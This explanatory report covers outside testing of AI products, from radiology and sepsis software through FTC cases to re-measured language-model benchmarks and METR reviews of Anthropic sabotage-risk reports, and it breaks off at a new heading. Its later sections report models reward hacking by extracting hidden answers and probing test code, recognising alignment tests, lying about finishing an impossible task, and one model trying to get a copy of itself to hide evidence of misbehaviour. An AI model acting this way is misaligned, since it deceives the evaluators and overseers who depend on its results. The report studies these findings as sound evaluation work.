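A hospital choosing between products needs to know how they compare on the same patients. Few hospitals can arrange such a test alone, so Dutch researchers set up Project AIR to compare radiology software already cleared for sale in Europe. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024) used images from seven Dutch hospitals to test seven products for detecting lung nodules on chest X-rays and two for estimating a child's age from the bones of the hand.

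Human readers had an average AUC of 0.81 on the chest X-rays. Four of the seven chest X-ray products did better, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, and the researchers found no clear difference between the other three and the readers. The two bone-age products were about as accurate as human readers. However, only 9 of the 17 eligible products took part. The researchers had invited vendors to join, as AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* describes, and a vendor that expects to do badly has a reason to decline. The results may therefore be better than a buyer would get from a product picked at random.

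A British comparison from May 2026 had less favorable results. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at a Sheffield hospital tested seven products on 5,235 chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*. They used consecutive X-rays of patients whom general practitioners had referred for any reason, so cancer was as rare as in ordinary practice. Of these patients, 1.4 percent had a cancer visible on the image.

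| Measure | Range across the seven products | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cancers detected | 20.8% to 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Patients without visible cancer correctly cleared | 58.9% to 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Flagged patients who had visible cancer | 1.5% to 28.4% | |
| False alarms beyond those in radiologists' reports | 10 to 2,039 | |

The products' AUCs were much closer together, at 0.80 to 0.94. The AUC measures how well a product ranks patients, but a hospital has to work with the cut-off at which the product reports a tumour. One vendor may set it to catch as many cancers as possible and another to avoid false alarms. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* estimates that if every false alarm led to a CT scan, the extra scans for these patients would cost between £1,200 and £244,000, depending on the product.

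Only about 72 of the 5,235 images showed a cancer, so the detection rates are very uncertain. For the most sensitive product, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points. The test also used a single hospital. A buyer could safely conclude that the best and worst products differ, but shouldn't put much weight on small differences in the ranking.

### Local acceptance tests in hospitals

Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a model on their own patients before relying on it, as do Patel and colleagues. But Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, advised hospitals to ask vendors how they had validated a tool and to monitor it once in use.

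Mass General Brigham's evaluation is a good model for such a test. Its staff retrained the sepsis model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, then ran it from March to August 2024. The software scored patients every 15 minutes but didn't show clinicians the scores, so the scores couldn't influence the treatment that later served as evidence of sepsis. No visit appeared in both the training and the test data. The staff also checked 35 patient records by hand to make sure their automatic definitions of sepsis worked.

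A hospital could turn this into an acceptance test by setting three criteria before it looks at the results: the threshold, the share of cases the model must catch, and the number of alerts nurses can handle. It should count alerts as staff would receive them. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours, so an early false alarm could suppress a correct one later. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the average AUC fell to 0.53.

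### Face recognition testing as a standing service

Most of the tests described so far were single studies, and some came years after the product went on sale. NIST has tested face recognition software continuously since 2017. Developers from around the world submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using large collections of photographs that the developers never see. NIST then publishes the error rates under each developer's name. One part of the programme tests how well the software can tell whether two photographs show the same person, and another tests how well it can find a person in a large database.

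This design prevents several of the problems discussed earlier. A developer can't train on the test images or record them, because NIST keeps both the images and the software. It also can't choose a flattering sample, and every product is tested on the same photographs. NIST can later test the software it holds for problems that a buyer could hardly detect from an overall accuracy figure. In 2019 it analysed 189 algorithms and reported that many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often for some ethnic groups than for others.

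NIST tests the software alone, so its results don't account for a shop's badly placed camera or a police officer who accepts the first name on a list of possible matches. Developers take part voluntarily and may submit a different version from the one they sell. NIST also doesn't set a pass mark. A police force could use the results to choose which products to consider, but would still need an acceptance test with its own cameras, database and staff.

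The design also depends on having a clear right answer, since NIST knows whose face is in each photograph.

### Two products whose claims failed

Buyers of consumer and security products often have no institution like NIST or a research hospital to check the seller's claims. In the United States, the FTC sometimes intervenes after the sale, as it did with Workado's detector of AI-written text and Evolv's weapons scanner. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

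Workado claimed that its AI text detector was 98 percent accurate on all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). It also advertised that it had trained the detector on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the FTC's complaint alleges that the detector was trained only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT.

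The 53 percent accuracy found in independent testing could mean two things. The FTC describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content, while Inside Global Tech's summary refers to AI-generated text outside academia. If the testers used only AI-generated text, the figure measures how often the detector identified that text but not how often it mislabeled human writing as AI-generated, and a teacher or editor would need to know both.

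Evolv sold scanners that it said could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the company also claimed the scanners would cut staffing costs by 70 percent. More than 800 schools in 40 states installed them, according to FTC figures published in Government Technology. In 2022 the scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing.

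The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false positive rate reached 50 percent, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. The sepsis alerts involved the same trade-off. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting for knives, but acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some, raise more false alarms and possibly need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts for harmless items, which the FTC said made the system resemble cheaper metal detectors. According to the complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the scanners detect only metallic objects.

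A school could have discovered much of this before signing by having staff carry a fixed set of knives and ordinary school bags through the scanner many times, at the setting it planned to use, and counting both the misses and the false alarms. Testing knives at a high setting and laptops at a low one would make both results look good, but no school could use the two settings at once.

The proposed settlement required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims about detection and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. As with Workado, the remedy came after customers had paid. Both cases are poor evidence of how often sellers exaggerate, because the FTC selects cases in which it already suspects a problem.

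### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Many newer products are built on language models, and their buyers have no equivalent of NIST's photographs. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to explore what outside testing of such products would involve. It matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications or were about to, from ten industries including health care and finance. Each pair tested a particular application, such as a tool that summarises medical records, in its real setting instead of testing the underlying model.

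Participants found it hard to decide what to test, because an application can fail in many ways and a general benchmark rarely shows which failures matter to a particular business. The deployer, who understood the business, had to work out the criteria with the tester, who understood the methods.

Few deployers had a suitable set of test cases ready, so testers often had to create realistic ones, including rare and hostile cases, with help from people who knew the field. A company launching a new chatbot, for example, has nothing like the thousands of past patients with known outcomes that a hospital can use to test a sepsis model.

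Testers also found that they often couldn't judge an application by its final answer alone. Many applications search for documents, pass them to a model and then check the result, and the answer can be good even when one of these steps is faulty. Testers who could examine each step separately were better able to find the cause of a problem, but they needed more access and more of the deployer's time.

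Many testers used language models to score the outputs because people couldn't read them all, and the pilot's organisers advised them to do this carefully. The pilot didn't measure how often outside testers and the deployer's own staff reached different verdicts. Its participants had volunteered, so companies less interested in testing would probably find the work harder.

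## Language-model scores measured again by outsiders

Developers of language models publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and buyers use these scores to compare models. Outsiders can run many of the same benchmarks, and they have now measured a fair number of the published scores again. Some of their results match the developers' almost exactly. The large disagreements mostly come from differences in the model version, how each organisation ran it or which benchmarks it chose.

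### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement concerns o3, an OpenAI model that is now old. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it gave the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said o3 could solve over 25 percent of the problems in "aggressive test-time compute settings", while no other model solved even 2 percent. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on an answer.

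OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it within days and measured a score of about 10 percent on FrontierMath. The released model used less computing power than the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used a stronger harness. The problems differed too, because Epoch had updated FrontierMath between the two tests. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each difference affected the score.

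According to Gülen (2025), OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December that matched Epoch's result of 10 percent. A careful reader could therefore have predicted that result, although Chen had quoted the higher figure. The episode is weak evidence of dishonesty, but it shows that a headline score may come from a product that is not for sale.

OpenAI had also paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and disclosed it only around the time of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

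The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Epoch's Elliot Glazer, who personally believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had finished its own evaluation.

Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, that would suggest it had learned from their solutions. But a set of 50 can reveal only a large difference, because a model that solves 10 percent of such problems on average could easily get two or eight right by chance instead of five.

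### ARC Prize's tests of two versions of o3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, tested o3 before and after its release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version solved 75.7 percent of the puzzles in one set within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5 percent.

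The released version did much worse on the same benchmark, solving 41 percent of the puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that the released version was a different model, tuned for chat and other products and offered with less computing power than the preview had used. It also said that the preview's training had included 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released version had no direct training on the benchmark. An outside organisation had run the December test properly and published the result, but a customer who relied on it would still have overestimated the released model.

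ARC Prize has rules to stop a score from misleading people in other ways. It keeps its most secret puzzles for a competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in 2025 solved 24 percent of a harder set. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that testing commercial models on the secret puzzles would reveal them to the developers, so the organisers made a separate "semi-private" set for those models, with its own leaderboard. The limit on computing costs stops a company from buying a higher place on that leaderboard. In November 2025 ARC Prize announced the ARC Prize Verified programme.

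Testers also need a rule for scoring missing answers. At its medium setting, o3 returned answers to 93 of 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At its high setting, o3 answered only 37 and got 82 percent of those right. Its score on all 100 puzzles would be about 30 percent if every missing answer were counted as wrong, and 93 percent if every one were counted as right. ARC Prize left this run off the leaderboard. It had noticed that the answers that came back first were more often right, so the 82 percent was probably too high.

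### US government tests of Chinese models

Testers have more control over an open-weight model because they can run the developer's files on their own computers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has used this approach to test several Chinese models whose developers had published scores.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had reported 90.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and CAISI (2026) measured 90 percent. CAISI ran this benchmark partly to check its own setup. Because it reproduced DeepSeek's result, lower scores on other benchmarks were less likely to be due to a fault in how it ran the model.

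DeepSeek's published results made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI instead placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of this difference came from the choice of benchmarks. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models it had seemed to match. But it fell well behind on three benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported:

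| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench, rewriting software tools in another programming language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking exercises | 32% | 46% |

CAISI estimated the hacking score of DeepSeek's V4 Pro from a subset of the exercises. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones where V4 Pro did well. A buyer who only checked DeepSeek's published figures might have confirmed them and still overrated the model.

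Three months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that the model was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI again reproduced some of the developer's results, this time on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026.

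The GLM-5.2 test also shows why an outsider needs the developer's advice. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how the model should set out its explanation and answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

CAISI has no commercial stake in these models, but it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST quoted the US Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Committing to benchmarks in advance doesn't fully remove this concern, since CAISI chose them and built some itself.

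The UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on its narrow hacking tasks. CAISI, its US counterpart, had reached the same conclusion about the model's hacking ability. Agreement from a second tester makes a purely American bias less likely, though the two institutes work closely together and may share methods.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2, included for comparison, a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software. CAISI's own report had given it 21.4 percent about two weeks earlier, so even government testers who share a benchmark can differ by a few points on the same model. The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is much less certain than their estimates for other models because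 it is based on this one benchmark of 41 tasks.

### Where the scores agree and where they differ

Epoch AI looked for exaggeration more systematically by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models, one per company, with its own measurements. It found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. The eighth, for a Mistral model, came from a third party whose result Mistral had endorsed.

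Each comparison was fairly weak evidence, because Epoch's measurements had standard errors of 2 to 3 points. A developer could have added 3 points to its score without Epoch noticing. The seven comparisons are more informative together. Six developers reported higher scores than Epoch measured, but the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. Large exaggerations seem to be rare among the leading companies, at least on this benchmark.

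Results differ much more when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek's own score for V4 Pro as 80.6 percent, while CAISI measured 74 percent. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek exaggerated its score.

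| Model and benchmark | Published score | Outside score | Known differences in setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% (Epoch AI) | Version of the model, computing power, set of problems and possibly the harness |
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% (Epoch AI) | Testers use their own prompts and settings |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% (Epoch AI) | Same |
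| Grok 4, GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% (Epoch AI) | Same |
| Llama 4 Maverick, GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% (Epoch AI) | Same |
| DeepSeek R1, GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 71.7% (Epoch AI) | Same |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 90% (CAISI) | CAISI ran the model itself with the developer's recommended settings |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 74% (CAISI) | Probably the prompt, harness and token budget |

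In a post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the maker of Kimi K3. The scores ranged from about 55 to 72 percent, according to The Decoder. CAISI had measured 56.2 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, near the bottom of that range, so another tester with a different harness could have reported a much higher score without making a mistake.

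Outside testers also make mistakes, so when their score is lower than the developer's, either one could be wrong. Many testers reach open-weight models through hosting companies, and Epoch found hosts that cut answers short or returned errors. One host did not receive the setting for how hard the model should reason, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model's score on one agent benchmark varied by 23 percentage points depending on which interface the tester used.

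*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run each model twice, once with the company's preferred tools and once with a standard setup, and publish both results when the model launches. This seems worth the extra cost for agents, because their scores depend so much on the harness.

### Successes won by cheating

Two testers who use identical setups can still disagree about what counts as a success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a program usually scores them. A model can sometimes pass the program's check without doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

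METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, based on automatic scores. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and discounting these cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in summer 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

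| Treatment of attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure could underestimate its ability. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

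It still concluded that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of its competitors, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible use of the evidence, but it means the outside conclusion depended on internal testing where the outside test had failed.

METR runs each task six times, then searches the roughly 1,000 records for cheating using language models, keywords and manual checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Several people review the suspicious runs before anyone changes a score. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

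A developer could follow the same procedure, but it may have a stake in how strictly it applies the rules, just as it does in which harness it chooses. METR has less reason to favour a high or a low estimate. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

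OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the evaluation wasn't completely free of OpenAI's control. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and didn't change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

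### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for this before OpenAI released it in April 2026. In one test, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50 percent on a set of questions, such as a warning that a high score could lead to restrictions on its use. A scheming model might deliberately answer badly, but GPT-5.5 got 99.6 percent right.

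The model's written reasoning makes this result less reassuring. In 52 percent of samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). In some, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". When Apollo removed the incentive to do badly, the share fell to zero.

The model may have answered honestly because it is honest, or because it realised that someone was checking. It showed no suspicion in the other 48 percent of samples. Even if all the wrong answers were in these samples, the model got more than 99 percent of these samples right, so it usually answered honestly without showing suspicion. It could still have recognised the test without writing that down.

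Models seem to be getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Across Apollo Research's tests, 22.1 percent of GPT-5.5's samples showed moderate or stronger signs of this recognition, compared with 17.3 percent for pre-release GPT-5.4 and 11.7 percent for pre-release GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, tested in May 2026, recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had studied before.

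A model that recognises tests doesn't always behave well in them. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29 percent of samples, up from 7 percent for GPT-5.4. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour, because a lie during a test shows that the model sometimes lies, whether or not it recognised the test.

### Why outsiders face these problems too

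Hiring an outsider to run a test doesn't fix bugs in its tasks or make an artificial scenario more realistic. A scoring program that gives credit for a copied answer will do so whoever runs the test. Models also respond to clues in the scenario, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat, and these clues can appear in anyone's tests.

Outsiders may be at a disadvantage, because they often need the model's raw reasoning to notice either problem. Developers can withhold that reasoning, though OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo access to it since GPT-5. Developers can also monitor a model while their staff use it for real work, when it is less likely to treat the situation as a test. OpenAI's monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about it.

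METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if future models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had only learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional test before release can't settle this question, because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

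Outsiders can still contribute tests that the developer has never used. These give some evidence of whether a model has become more honest or has only learned to recognise the company's own tests, at least until models learn to recognise the new ones too.

### Comparing two runs question by question

When a developer and an outsider have used the same questions, they can learn much more by comparing individual answers than by comparing overall scores. Suppose a developer reports 80 percent on a set of 200 questions, and an outsider runs the same set and gets 72 percent. If we treat the runs as separate samples, the gap in standard errors is:

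(0.80 − 0.72) ÷ √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 200) = 0.08 ÷ 0.0425 = 1.9

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time. That is just above the usual 5 percent cutoff, so the outside tester couldn't claim to have found a real difference.

But this calculation ignores the fact that both runs used the same questions. Some questions are easy and some are hard, and this affects both runs in the same way. Now suppose that the developer shares its item-level results, and they look like this:

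| | Outsider's run correct | Outsider's run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's run correct | 136 | 24 |
| Developer's run wrong | 8 | 32 |

The runs agree on 168 questions, which therefore tell us nothing about which run did better. On the other 32, only the developer's run was correct 24 times and only the outsider's run 8 times. If the two setups were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one run as the other, like the toss of a coin. The paired comparison, known as McNemar's test, gives:

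(24 − 8) ÷ √(24 + 8) = 16 ÷ 5.66 = 2.8

Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 only about 0.7 percent of the time. The evidence for a real difference is now strong, although neither overall score has changed.

Item-level results can also weaken the evidence. If the developer's run alone had been correct on 50 questions and the outsider's alone on 34, the overall scores would still be 80 and 72 percent, but the paired test would give 1.7. With these two scores, the test can give anything from 1.6 to 4.0 depending on how the answers overlap, so the outsider can't tell from the overall scores whether the difference is probably noise or almost certainly real.

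A paired test shows which answers to check, but not who made the mistake. The outsider can read its answers to the 24 questions that only the developer's run got right. If most of them stop mid-sentence, the service hosting the model for the outsider probably cut them short. If they are complete but wrong, the developer may have used a better prompt or more computing power. If they look correct, the two organisations probably scored answers differently.

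Developers can share these results without leaking the questions. A public benchmark's questions are already available, and for a private benchmark that both organisations hold, the developer can send only the question numbers, each marked right or wrong. The list should include every run, not only the best one.

A few outside testers already publish detailed results. ARC Prize, for example, posts models' responses to its public puzzles and the software it used to run them, so anyone can repeat the test. Developers should do the same for the scores they advertise, or at least give their results for each test item to outsiders who repeat the test.

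## Case reports of experts checking a developer's own safety findings

An outsider can rerun a benchmark and compare the results question by question. But a conclusion such as "this model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe" isn't a test score that outside experts can reproduce, so they have to review the whole argument behind it.

METR has published several such reviews in enough detail for readers to see how its questions changed the developers' findings. These case reports can show that outside checks can find errors, but not how often they do. The companies volunteered, and most had some control over what METR published. Nobody compared the reviews with what the developer's own staff would have found by spending the same time looking for the same errors. METR also took part in nearly all of the published cases, so the results may reflect METR's skill more than the value of outside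 checks in general.

### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report considered nine ways a model could do such damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. Its argument rested mainly on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

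METR began its review on 20 August, about ten weeks before publication. Anthropic gave a small METR team the complete draft and a version marking the passages it planned to remove before publication. It also gave them a review by Anthropic staff and samples of data from earlier tests. The team could question Anthropic employees in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

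Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions to its report. METR found that they were small, that the public version marked each one, and that Anthropic had good reasons for them. At METR's request, Anthropic summarised one redacted passage, which explained how the company had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and related models. Comments from a reviewer who has read both versions help readers, who can't otherwise tell whether the redactions hide the report's weakest points.

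#### The checklist of assumptions

METR then sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions on which its review would depend. For each one, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. They included the following:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.
- Anthropic had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.
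- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any stage of training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this.
- METR's access was good enough to draw out performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.

An outsider can't establish most of these facts by testing the finished model. Yet if one of them is false, even a well-run test can mislead. For instance, a tester who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning has learned little if the developer trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning.

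METR has published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. It also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

#### The follow-up questions and the interview

METR next asked for more detail on five subjects, including whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.

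Anthropic had also stated in the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because the report treated the written reasoning as a fairly reliable sign of what the model was doing, and a model under such pressure may learn to leave things out of that reasoning.

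METR received some of the reasoning behind Anthropic's estimates of how much "effective compute" had grown between its models, but couldn't directly verify the estimates. Effective compute is the amount of computing power that a fixed set of methods would need to match a model's performance.

To test the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, since one employee is unlikely to know the truth about all ten assumptions.

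#### What changed

METR's final review lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier version. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion, and minor if it is very unlikely to change that conclusion. Some of the final 12 issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

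The main remaining disagreement was about the same subject as the corrected answer. METR thought Opus 4 might pursue unwanted goals by instinct, without mentioning them in its reasoning. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

Testing the model would probably not have exposed the mistake about training, because the evidence was in Anthropic's records. METR exposed it by continuing to ask, but only because Anthropic found and reported the evidence against its own answer. A developer that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little except one interview to help it detect the deception.

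### Publishing a review of each version

Anthropic also revised its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. METR received one version on 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March, after asking more than two dozen questions and sharing a draft of its criticisms. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues because of the revisions. One of these was its objection that Anthropic looked for the origin of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training might also produce them.

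METR published reviews of both versions of Anthropic's report and recommends that readers use the first review, because it covers the report as originally submitted. Publishing both reviews is good practice, because if an outside reviewer publishes only the final one, a report that needed a lot of correction will look as if it was sound from the start.

Some of Anthropic's private answers persuaded METR to withdraw criticisms. Another showed that an experiment on covert behaviour had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse in it than Anthropic had reported. This finding made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

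### A survey that couldn't support its conclusion

METR was much more critical of a different Anthropic report from February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

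The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. But five of the 16 had first answered differently. According to METR's March review, three had called it likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, while others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

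METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, reports that METR's questions revealed that one of the five participants had never directly answered whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic thought this person was clearly answering a different question and counted the missing answer as a no. A correct summary would have been that 15 participants answered no after the follow-up and one didn't answer.

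METR found further problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Fifteen people who each saw a 40 percent chance would have produced the same result as fifteen who saw none.
- The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. A table containing the crucial question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.
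- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and they may have felt pressure to change their minds. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong.
- METR's own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately.

The third problem would bias the result even if every conversation were fair. Some of the employees who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, but nobody asked them to reconsider, so corrections could only lower the count.

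METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic tried to show that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but partial automation might be dangerous too. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the research direction.

METR found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

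Much of that additional evidence appeared only after the model's release, so it can reassure people that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6 but couldn't have helped Anthropic decide in advance. A later, more capable model might cause harm before the public record shows anything unusual. METR therefore recommended better surveys, with more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent. It also recommended using earlier indicators, such as how fast Anthropic's algorithms are becoming more efficient.

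METR's review took about nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither Anthropic's report nor the review covered.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

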